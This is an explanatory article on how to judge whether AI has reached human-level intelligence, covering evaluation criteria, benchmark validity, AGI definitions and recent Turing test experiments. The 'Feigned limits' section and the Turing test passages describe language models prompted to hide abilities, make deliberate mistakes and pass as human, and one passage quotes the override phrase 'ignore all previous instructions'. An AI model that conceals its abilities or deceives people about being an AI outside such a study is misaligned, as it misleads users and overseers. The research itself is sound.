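# Judging whether AI has reached human-level intelligence: criteria, evaluator bias, wagers and forecasts

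## What a judgement of human-level intelligence involves

A machine with human-level intelligence would match humans in cognitive ability across many domains. Building one was an early goal of artificial intelligence (AI) research, and researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a machine has reached that level. No instrument measures intelligence directly, in people or in machines, so someone has to choose criteria, collect results and judge whether the results meet them. The same is true of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name today for a machine with broad, human-level cognitive ability, though the term has no agreed definition.

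A judgement about whether AI has reached human-level intelligence has four parts. The criterion is the stated condition the machine must meet. The evidence is the record of what the machine did and under what conditions. The judge is the person, panel or public that compares the evidence with the criterion. Because evidence is rarely clear-cut, the judge also needs a rule for doubtful cases, such as a faulty question, a result nobody can repeat, or a split panel.

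An invented example shows how much the verdict depends on each part of the judgement. Suppose testers give a program called Quill five tests, each scored out of 100: arithmetic, reading, summarising a report, planning a journey, and writing a letter of condolence. The median adult scores 60 on every test. Quill scores 70, 90, 70, 30 and 60. The testers agreed beforehand to call Quill human-level if its average reached 60. They let it use a calculator program, and one marker graded the letter. Someone then complains that the reading test was on the internet before the developers trained Quill. Nobody can show that Quill's training data included the test, and the testers count a test unless someone proves a leak. Quill's average is 64, so it passes.

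| What changes, with everything else as before | Quill's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Average of 64 | Human-level |
| Criterion: Quill must reach 60 on every test | 30 on planning | Not human-level |
| Evidence: no calculator, and arithmetic falls to 40 | Average of 58 | Not human-level |
| Judge: another marker finds the letter hollow and gives it 35 | Average of 59 | Not human-level |
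| Rule for doubtful cases: leave out any test that may have leaked | Average of 57.5 on four tests | Not human-level |

Quill is the same program in every row, and each of the changes is reasonable. Many people would require a pass in every test, or take away the calculator if the adults had none. The example deliberately uses thin margins. A program that scored 95 on everything would probably still pass after all four changes, and nobody would argue much about the result.

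### The choices inside "human-level"

Much of the difficulty sits in the criterion, because "human-level" is shorthand for several decisions that speakers seldom spell out.

A judgement of human-level intelligence depends partly on which humans the machine is compared with, which researchers call the reference group. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes a 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind in which the lowest grade of AGI, "emerging", requires a machine to equal or slightly beat an unskilled human at a wide range of nonphysical tasks. OpenAI's charter instead refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which presumably means outperforming people who do that work professionally. A machine could meet DeepMind's lowest grade and still fall far short of OpenAI's standard.

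A human average depends on who was tested and under what conditions. *H-ARC* (2024) reports how people did on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, and warns that their average score is not an absolute measure of human ability. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and were paid at one rate. Higher pay for correct answers, stricter time limits or a broader sample might have changed the average. The paper suggests that asking whether any human can in principle solve a given puzzle would give a more durable answer. It would also set a much higher standard. Some comparisons use no human measurements at all. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring a machine against an inflated idea of what people can do.

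Someone must then choose which abilities count. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, common definitions of AGI dropped physical abilities. They narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", since different problems need different abilities and some abilities interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. If Gopnik is right, anyone who sets a criterion is selecting some abilities over others and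 has to defend that selection.

Quill's 30 for planning raises a further matter, which is whether strength in one area may pay for weakness in another. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, sets out the usual ways of combining results. Write $R(\pi,\mu)$ for the score of system $\pi$ on task $\mu$, and take its expected value $\mathbb{E}$, because a system may not score the same twice. Over a set of tasks $M$, worst-case performance is

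$$\Phi_{min}(\pi, M) = \min_{\mu \in M} \mathbb{E}[R(\pi, \mu)]$$

and best-case performance is the same expression with the maximum. Average-case performance is

$$\Phi(\pi, M, p) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\, \mathbb{E}[R(\pi, \mu)]$$

where $p(\mu)$ is the weight on each task and the weights add up to 1. For Quill, with equal weights, the three figures are 30, 90 and 64. The worst case allows no compensation at all. The average allows as much as the weights permit: give planning a weight of 0.4 and each other test 0.15, and Quill's average drops to 55.5, below the bar, without any change to the scores. Hernández-Orallo adds that the scores need a common scale, or a task with a range of 0 to 10,000 will swamp one with a range of 0 to 1. He also notes that researchers often choose the problems on which they evaluate their own method, and that this can turn a supposed average into something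 closer to the best case.

The last of these decisions concerns tools, time and cost. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that a student who fails a problem in mental arithmetic may solve it at once with pen and paper. They describe a dispute that raises the same issue about large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from text to predict the next word. Webb and colleagues found that LLMs matched or beat average people at letter-string analogies, in which the solver sees how one string of letters changes and must change another in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's group answered that the shuffled version requires counting along the alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run a short program. The judgement of whether the models could reason by analogy thus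 depended partly on whether they were allowed a tool for counting.

Time also matters. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Millière and Rathkopf cite work in which longer reasoning raised scores on hard mathematics and science questions. A model can therefore fail a question that it would answer correctly if allowed to reason for longer. The AI researcher Joscha Bach would also consider the resources a system uses. He thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet, or use vast computing power on the simplest query, so he would reject some systems that meet a criterion with no limits on data or computing power.

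### Performance and competence

The argument about tools rests on the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) describes competence as what a system knows, and performance as what it does when someone prompts it to express that knowledge. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

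Psychologists have learnt to look past such slips. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea about gravity, but that may be poor motor control. When researchers instead showed infants puppet shows in which an object floated without support, the infants stared at it longer than at objects resting on a surface, as if the floating surprised them. This test required no motor control, so it revealed knowledge that the infants' clumsiness had hidden. Removing a physical obstacle did not reveal a hidden capacity for syntax in Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers taught American Sign Language in case chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for speech. Nim learnt some words and short phrases but never the syntax, and Firestone concludes that the difference from humans is probably real.

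Because talk of a program's "knowledge" invites objections, Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction between performance and competence without that word. They define performance as how closely behaviour fits a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A system can perform well without competence, like a student who cheats, or fail despite having it, like a student who panics. They think researchers who study LLMs nearly always watch for the first possibility and overlook the second.

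Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists prompt format and output limits among the things that can lower a model's score.

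The claim that a system has an ability but the test didn't bring it out can excuse any failure. The infant and chimpanzee studies suggest a fair way to use this excuse, which is to name the obstacle, remove it and test again. Even then, "ideal conditions" have no natural limit, and with enough hints and tools the tester may be supplying the ability under test. Anyone proposing a criterion therefore has to specify whether it concerns performance or competence. An employer who wants to know whether a system can do a job as things stand needs only to assess performance, but someone who claims that a machine has a human-level mind has to infer competence.

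### Proxies and construct validity

A judgement of human-level intelligence nearly always relies on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for intelligence. The test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a human, became one such proxy. Another is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what its makers say it measures.

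*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The link between any two of these may be weak. AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model does with larger numbers. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a cruder failure, in which a system that had successfully picked out malignant skin cancers in photographs was relying on the presence of a ruler as an important cue. Photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one.

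One check on validity goes back to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should rise and fall together, which is convergent validity. Those scores should correlate less with scores on tests of unrelated abilities, which is discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both ideas to LLMs. Agreement among tests is weaker evidence of validity if they all share a flaw, such as leaked questions.

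Bean's group had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced LLM benchmarks, all from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The finding most relevant here may be that 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline. For the rest, a reader needs human scores from another source to judge whether a result is "human-level". These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Newer benchmarks may be better.

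Exams written for people provide human scores for comparison, but Mitchell objects that a machine with a given score on the bar exam won't necessarily be able to do what a person with that score can do. The exam's validity rests on experience with human candidates, in whom legal knowledge tends to come with many other abilities.

### Where the terms came from

"Human-level AI" describes AI by comparison with humans. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI and wanted a less provocative title than their working one, "Real AI". Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), and the book came out under that name in 2005. Goertzel and Pennachin avoided "strong AI" partly because it implied that everyone else's work was "weak", and partly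 because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

Someone later pointed out to Goertzel that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. By advanced AGI, Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can take over wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. He also doubted that they would stay at the human level for long, because even a machine that only reproduced human intelligence would work without tiring and people could copy it at will.

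The meanings of "AGI" and "human-level AI" diverged early and have kept shifting. In September 2026, two weeks after OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent, Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separated generality from level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google considers them general and so dates AGI to their appearance. Others now use "AGI" to mean something well above any human. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Depending on the author, AGI comes before human-level AI, coincides with it or lies beyond it, so a claim about either needs to come with its author's definition.

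### Why wagers and forecasts make the problem acute

A wager needs more precise criteria for human-level intelligence than an ordinary debate does, because on a fixed date somebody has to pay according to words the parties wrote years before. Forecasts have the same difficulty, though it is less obvious. Someone who puts 40% on "AGI by 2030" is estimating the chance of a future verdict, so the figure combines a belief about machines with a guess about how whoever settles the question will interpret it.

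What people mean by "intelligence" also changes over time. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that chess served as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then mattered much less to the discussion. If two people had bet on machine intelligence in 1990 with chess as the criterion, the bet would have had a clear result in 1997, but they probably wouldn't have agreed on what it meant. A bet on "when machines can think" would have addressed the right question, but they would have had no way to settle it.

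A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI ran into the same problem, with far more money at stake than any bet. For years it had a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the wording changed. The public definition, from OpenAI's 2018 charter, was about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and it specified neither a test nor a judge. By the 2023 agreement, according to documents described by The Information, the criterion had become the ability to generate the maximum profits OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Profits can be counted, but they are a poor measure of intelligence. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI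 it made. In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 regardless of technical progress, which Willison takes to mean that the clause no longer applies.

Microsoft and OpenAI could rewrite the criterion, replace the judge and finally drop the question because both preferred a new deal to an argument. Bettors find it harder to change their terms, because by the time they notice a gap in the wording, one of them usually stands to lose money by closing it.

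## The Turing test as a criterion

Turing (1950) proposed the best-known criterion for machine intelligence in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game that does not require a definition of intelligence. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator and answer typed questions. The interrogator has to work out which is which, while the man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

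Later in the same paper, the machine's opponent is a man, and the judge no longer has to guess anyone's sex. Most researchers now use "Turing test" to mean this simpler version, in which a judge exchanges text with one human and one machine and has to pick the human.

Typed answers hide the machine's body and voice, which Turing considered irrelevant, and the questions can cover almost anything. His examples were a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and a sum. The imagined witness takes thirty seconds to do the sum and gets it wrong by 100. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but later says that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose.

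Turing thought that a machine that did well in the imitation game would be enough to answer critics, but he did not claim that every thinking machine could do well. A man pretending to be a calculating machine would give himself away at once by his slow arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might lose the game because it thinks very differently from a person, so losing is only weak evidence that a machine cannot think.

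### What Turing left open

Turing's paper sets no clear pass mark. He originally asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's place as when a man poses as a woman, so the standard depends on how well men pose as women. If men fool the interrogator in 30% of games, a machine needs to do so in only 30%. Many people have instead taken the pass mark from another passage, where Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast about machines around the year 2000, not part of the criterion.

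The five minutes come from the same forecast. Experimenters often run the test for that long, but *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* describes a game that lasts as long as the interrogator wants. Turing also didn't specify where the judges should come from or whether to pay them for being right. Anyone who runs the test has to set these rules, as Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil found when they bet on it.

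The early contests produced little of interest. In the early 1990s the businessman Hugh Loebner set up an annual prize for chatbots. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025), a program called PC Therapist won the first three editions, when everybody agreed that no program could pass. Marvin Minsky publicly urged Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize". In 2014 the organisers of an event in London announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed because it persuaded about a third of the judges that it was human. They had based their pass mark on Turing's forecast that judges would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for odd English and gaps in knowledge.

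### Two players or three

Turing mentioned a two-party form of the game, in which the judge talks to only one witness and says whether it is human. He compared it to an oral examination, in which an examiner finds out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) ran the test with five-minute conversations. Judges called OpenAI's GPT-4 human 54% of the time, real humans 67%, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22%. In a repeat with students, the later GPT-4o reached 77% and humans 71%. GPT-4 passes if the machine has to fool half the judges, but fails if it has to do as well as people. *Who are you?* summarises a much larger two-party experiment, in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes and judged whether their partner was a human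 or a bot. They were right in 68% of games overall, and in 60% of the games against a bot.

The three-party form is harder for the machine. A judge with one witness has to compare it with their own idea of how people chat, which may be inaccurate. A judge with two witnesses can compare the machine directly with a person, so differences in tone or knowledge are easier to see. In the two-party form, a trusting judge can also call every witness human, which gives the machine a perfect score, and a suspicious judge can call every witness a machine. The three-party form prevents both because the judge knows that exactly one witness is human and must choose between them.

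A score of 50% also means different things in the two forms of the test. In the two-party form, a machine that half the judges call human may still seem less human than people do. In the three-party form, 50% means that judges picked the machine over a real person half the time. In earlier three-party experiments, which used older language models, judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

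### The three-party experiments

Jones and Bergen (2026) reported the first clear success in this form of the test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They posted the paper as a preprint in March 2025, and the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published it with an additional experiment in May 2026.

The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness. The judge saw both conversations on a split screen. After up to five minutes, judges chose which witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and explained the choice. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

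The machine witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. A short prompt told all the language models that they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge they were human. It also gave them recent news and facts that the human witnesses would know, such as the rate of pay. In some games, the prompt also told GPT-4.5 and LLaMa to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona and these two models because they did best in a trial of five prompts and seven models, so the experiment shows what well-prepared systems can do.

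A witness's win rate is the share of games in which the judge took it for the human.

| Witness | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
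| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

Judges took GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human, and the real person for the machine, nearly three times in four, compared with the half expected from guessing. The students were harder to fool than the Prolific workers, possibly because they could ask each other about campus slang and lunch spots, but they still usually picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human.

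The last column comes from the additional experiment, which tested whether five minutes had been too short. Jones and Bergen recruited 205 new people from Prolific and made every game last fifteen minutes, for 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the experiment used GPT-5 instead. It won 89 of 150 games, which was only marginally above chance after correcting for running several tests. LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% to 56% with the same prompt and the same source of judges. With about 150 games on each side, a drop of that size could easily be chance, though extra time may also help judges a little.

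Whether a model passes depends largely on the win rate required. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa pass without a persona if the standard is the 30% in Turing's forecast, but neither did so reliably by Jones and Bergen's standard of 50%.

### A pass as a null result

Under Jones and Bergen's rule, a machine passes if judges do no better than chance at identifying the human. The test therefore relies on the absence of a difference, which can have causes unrelated to how well the machine imitates a person. For example, judges who never read the messages would have to guess and would pick any machine as the human about half the time, so it would pass.

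ELIZA was there to rule this out. If the judges had all been guessing, it too would have scored about 50%, but its win rate was significantly below that in both groups. Some of the judges may still have been guessing. Suppose that a share $g$ of verdicts are blind guesses and that every other verdict correctly rejects ELIZA. ELIZA's win rate is then

$$w_{\text{ELIZA}} = \frac{g}{2}$$

so a win rate of 23% leaves room for up to 46% of the verdicts to be guesses. Even that much guessing would not explain away GPT-4.5's success. Guesses pull every win rate towards 50%, and for GPT-4.5 to reach 73% in spite of them, the judges who were paying attention would have had to choose it about 93% of the time.

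Sample size is a more serious worry. LLaMa with the persona won 49 of its 108 games against students, or 45%. This counts as a pass because 108 games are too few to show that its true win rate is below 50%. With about 320 games, the same percentage would have been a fail at the usual 5% significance level. A small or noisy experiment therefore makes it easier for a machine to pass, which is a flaw in the criterion. GPT-4.5's result in the five-minute games does not have this problem, because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups.

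The same caution applies to a Finnish experiment from May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, which has much less training text than English and differs greatly between its written and spoken forms. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the model passed. With 36 judges, though, the result is also compatible with people in general being right about two-thirds of the time, and the experiment did not include a weak machine like ELIZA to show that the judges could detect one.

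### What the judges asked about

Turing imagined an interrogator setting sums and chess problems, but Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk. In 61% of games they asked about daily life or personal details, and in 50% they probed opinions, emotions, humour or experiences (a game could fall into more than one category). Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning.

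The judges' reasons for their verdicts follow the same pattern. The most common, at 27%, concerned style, such as a typo or a turn of phrase. Another 23% concerned how the conversation flowed, and many judges could only say that they had a feeling.

Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model abandon its prompt. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Judges were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Training data contains many descriptions of being in love, for example, so a model can easily produce another.

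In Finland, the judges' trust in style misled them. They cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of the human in 23 exchanges and were right in 2. The model wrote the way people speak, which these judges assumed a machine could not do. In older studies, where people from one group tried to pass as members of another, language had been the most reliable clue.

### Fallible judges

An old objection holds that the test is too easy because people readily see a mind in simple programs, a tendency known as the ELIZA effect. The experiments partly support this: nearly a quarter of verdicts favoured ELIZA, a program that matches keywords and fills in templates. But gullibility doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Some judges chose ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic, and they assumed an AI wouldn't be.

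Giving the same conversations to other judges provides better evidence that the human judges were fallible. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) asked programs to pick the human in 557 of the transcript pairs from the five-minute games. The original judges had been right in 54.6% of these games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.9%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, was right in 89.4% when it saw only the witnesses' messages. The conversations therefore contained signs of the machine that people had missed. Some of the programs' advantage may come from being newer than the witnesses, since their training data could have included text by GPT-4.5 or LLaMa. The persona misled Claude as well as people, reducing its accuracy from 95.8% to 59.0%.

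Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguish two reasons why judges may fail to identify a machine. Its text may be indistinguishable from human text, or it may differ in ways the judges don't use. To separate these cases, the researchers collected written answers by people and by GPT models to questions about short stories that involve irony or deception. A simple statistical model, using features such as length, typos and punctuation, distinguished GPT-4's answers from people's with 98% accuracy and GPT-5's with 93%. Human judges did better than chance with both, but clearly worse with GPT-5. These were single written answers, so the figures may not carry over to live chats.

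The detectors' success undermines the claim that the machines are indistinguishable from people, but it doesn't show that the machines lack intelligence. Dense punctuation identifies a text as machine-made and has no bearing on whether the writer can reason. The narrower claim that ordinary judges can't distinguish the machines from people within a few minutes still holds, and Turing asked for ordinary judges.

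### Feigned limits

Critics have also argued that the test is too hard because the machine has to deceive while the human only has to be honest. A machine that knows too much or answers too fast gives itself away, so a capable one has to hide some of its abilities. Jones and Bergen's results strongly support this objection. One of the best clues their judges found was ignorance, because a witness who did not know something that "any AI should know" was usually the human.

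The prompts support the same conclusion. GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games without the persona and 73% with it. Its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from how it was told to present itself. In the Finnish experiment, ChatGPT wrote its own instructions, which tell the player to seem ordinary rather than intelligent, forget details and avoid understanding too quickly.

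The comparison between GPT-4o and ELIZA is the strongest evidence against using the Turing test as a criterion of intelligence. GPT-4o can write working programs and summarise a legal document, while ELIZA can only rearrange what the user has typed. Yet GPT-4o without a persona won 21% of its games and ELIZA won 23%, which is not a significant difference. Because the test did not separate two systems with such different abilities, it has poor construct validity as a measure of intelligence.

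Jones and Bergen reply that the persona does not invalidate the result. Every program needs instructions, a developer could train the same behaviour into the model, and a model with no instructions would fail by admitting it is an AI. They add that superficial tricks can make a machine lose but can't make it win, since it has to seem more human than the real people it competes with. The first part of the reply is convincing, but the last part is less so. If judges decide largely on style, a machine can win that way, and something close to that happened with colloquial Finnish. The human witnesses also had no persona to play, and Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

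Both objections can be right, because the test is too easy for a system that imitates human style well and too hard for a capable system that does not imitate people.

### The case for the test

Gonçalves, a historian of Turing's work, thinks most critics misunderstand the purpose of the imitation game. On this reading, it was a thought experiment that Turing used to show that digital computers could be more than fast calculators, and he kept changing its details to answer particular opponents. Until 1949 he had been content with chess as the task. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess as bound by rules, and their objections that year made language the ability a machine had to master. This history weakens Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford's 1995 argument that a test of human conversation is biased towards one species.

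Gonçalves also argues that Turing would have barred programs like ELIZA, because the machine was supposed to learn human ways. In a 1951 broadcast, Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it turned out exactly as planned. The choice of average judges fits a remark he made in 1948, that people who can explain a machine's behaviour are little tempted to call it intelligent. He would have expected experts to err by denying that a machine was intelligent.

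Gonçalves's argument is persuasive about the aims of Turing's 1950 paper, and it would disqualify most Loebner entrants. It is harder to apply to GPT-4.5, which learnt its language from data but needed a prompt written for the test. The 1950 paper is also less strict than Gonçalves suggests. Turing answered the objection that perfect arithmetic would give a machine away by saying that a machine "programmed for playing the game" would put in mistakes calculated to confuse, which sounds much like following a persona prompt.

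A deeper objection is that imitating thought, however well, doesn't show that a machine thinks. John Searle and Ned Block made versions of this objection in the early 1980s, and Jefferson had anticipated them by demanding that a machine write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that nobody can check another person's feelings either, and that we rely on a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He added that a machine able to defend its choice of words under questioning would be hard to dismiss as a trick. His answer is persuasive, but it depends on an interrogator who questions the witness closely about the meaning of a line, and the judges in the recent experiments seldom did this.

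Gonçalves argues that the machines' success was still a discovery. It showed that a system can master language from patterns of use, without handwritten rules, and few people before then would have denied that using language takes intelligence. One can accept this and still doubt the test as a criterion, because a model's command of language is equally evident whether it wins or loses the game.

### A test of humanlikeness

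"Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness," Benjamin Bergen said of the test in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the results. Computers already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, so judges no longer treat knowledge as a sign that a witness is human and look for social behaviour instead. A display of intelligence could therefore expose a machine by 2025, whereas in 1950 a lack of it was most likely to do so.

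The judges compare each witness with their own ideas of a person and a machine. GPT-4.5 could seem more human than the real people because it fitted the judges' expectations better. Results can also change over time, because the same model with the same prompt might start to lose once people learn that models use slang and make typos.

Segersven and Henttonen treat the imitation game as a test of whether a system can pass as a member of a particular community. In an earlier experiment with rock climbers, a language model got the slang and facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

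## Criteria based on abilities, tasks and learning

The Turing test leaves the definition of intelligence to the judges, and Chollet complained in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that they have no clear definition themselves. The main alternatives replace the judges' impressions with a stated requirement that the machine outperform people at paid work, reach a given rank among people on a wide range of tasks, match a profile of human mental abilities, or learn new skills as efficiently as people do. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares one recent model with many published criteria, there is still no generally accepted test.

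### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The humans in this comparison are presumably professionals. The threshold is "most", which can be counted in several ways.

In a hypothetical economy, 60 cleaners earn $20,000 a year each, 30 clerks earn $40,000 and 10 lawyers earn $300,000. A machine outperforms the clerks and the lawyers but can't clean. It passes if the criterion is the share of occupations it has mastered (two of three) or the share of wages they earn (78%), but fails if the criterion is the share of workers they employ (40%).

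The value of each kind of work also changes. If a machine does clerical work for almost nothing, employers will stop paying much for it, and its share of economically valuable work will shrink. The work that keeps its value will largely be work machines can't do, so a machine could improve for years without ever doing "most" economically valuable work. To prevent this, the criterion would have to use a list of jobs and their values from a particular date.

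An advantage of the economic criterion is that it needs little inference. Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that people evaluate a system to predict how it will perform in use. Watching a machine keep accounts is a better way to find out whether it can do so than giving it an intelligence test.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that economic value is a poor guide to intelligence, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars. This seems a better objection to the profit figure in OpenAI's old agreement with Microsoft than to the charter, since no phone outperforms people at most work. Physical labour is a bigger difficulty for the charter, which doesn't exclude it, so a machine could equal any human mind and its inability to lay bricks would still count against it. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term,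 "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

### Levels of performance and generality

Google DeepMind's 2023 proposal, by Morris and colleagues, grades AI systems on performance and generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the definitions. Performance is "the depth of an AI system's capabilities", or how it compares with people on a given task. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds for the upper levels.

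| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4, Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human |

A system at any of these levels can be "narrow" or "general". AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, is a narrow Virtuoso. A general system must reach the level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that even the 2025 update of the proposal rated existing systems as Emerging AGI, not yet Competent.

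Todd defends the comparison with skilled people by arguing that employers hire specialists, not people picked at random. But the specialists change with the task, so the machine has to match the median translator at translation and the median programmer at programming. Hardly anyone could do both, let alone everything else on a long list. A Competent AGI would therefore have a wider range of skills than any individual, although the word "Competent" suggests ordinary ability.

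Competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile on most tasks, so a system that narrowly misses that percentile on a few tasks gets the same grade as one that can't do them at all. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a related criticism by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who think sorting systems into narrow and general is too crude. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

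The main practical obstacle is a lack of data. To place a system at the 50th or 90th percentile, testers need scores from many skilled people on the same tasks, and until someone collects them, a system's level is an informed opinion. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which treats the levels as a first step, reports that existing benchmarks lack robust comparisons with human performance and don't cover the full breadth of human cognition.

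### A profile of human abilities

Psychologists have spent a century working out which mental abilities to test in people. Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to do well in a range of information-processing tasks. Psychologists identify these abilities by giving many tests to many people and using factor analysis to find groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together. This method produced the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

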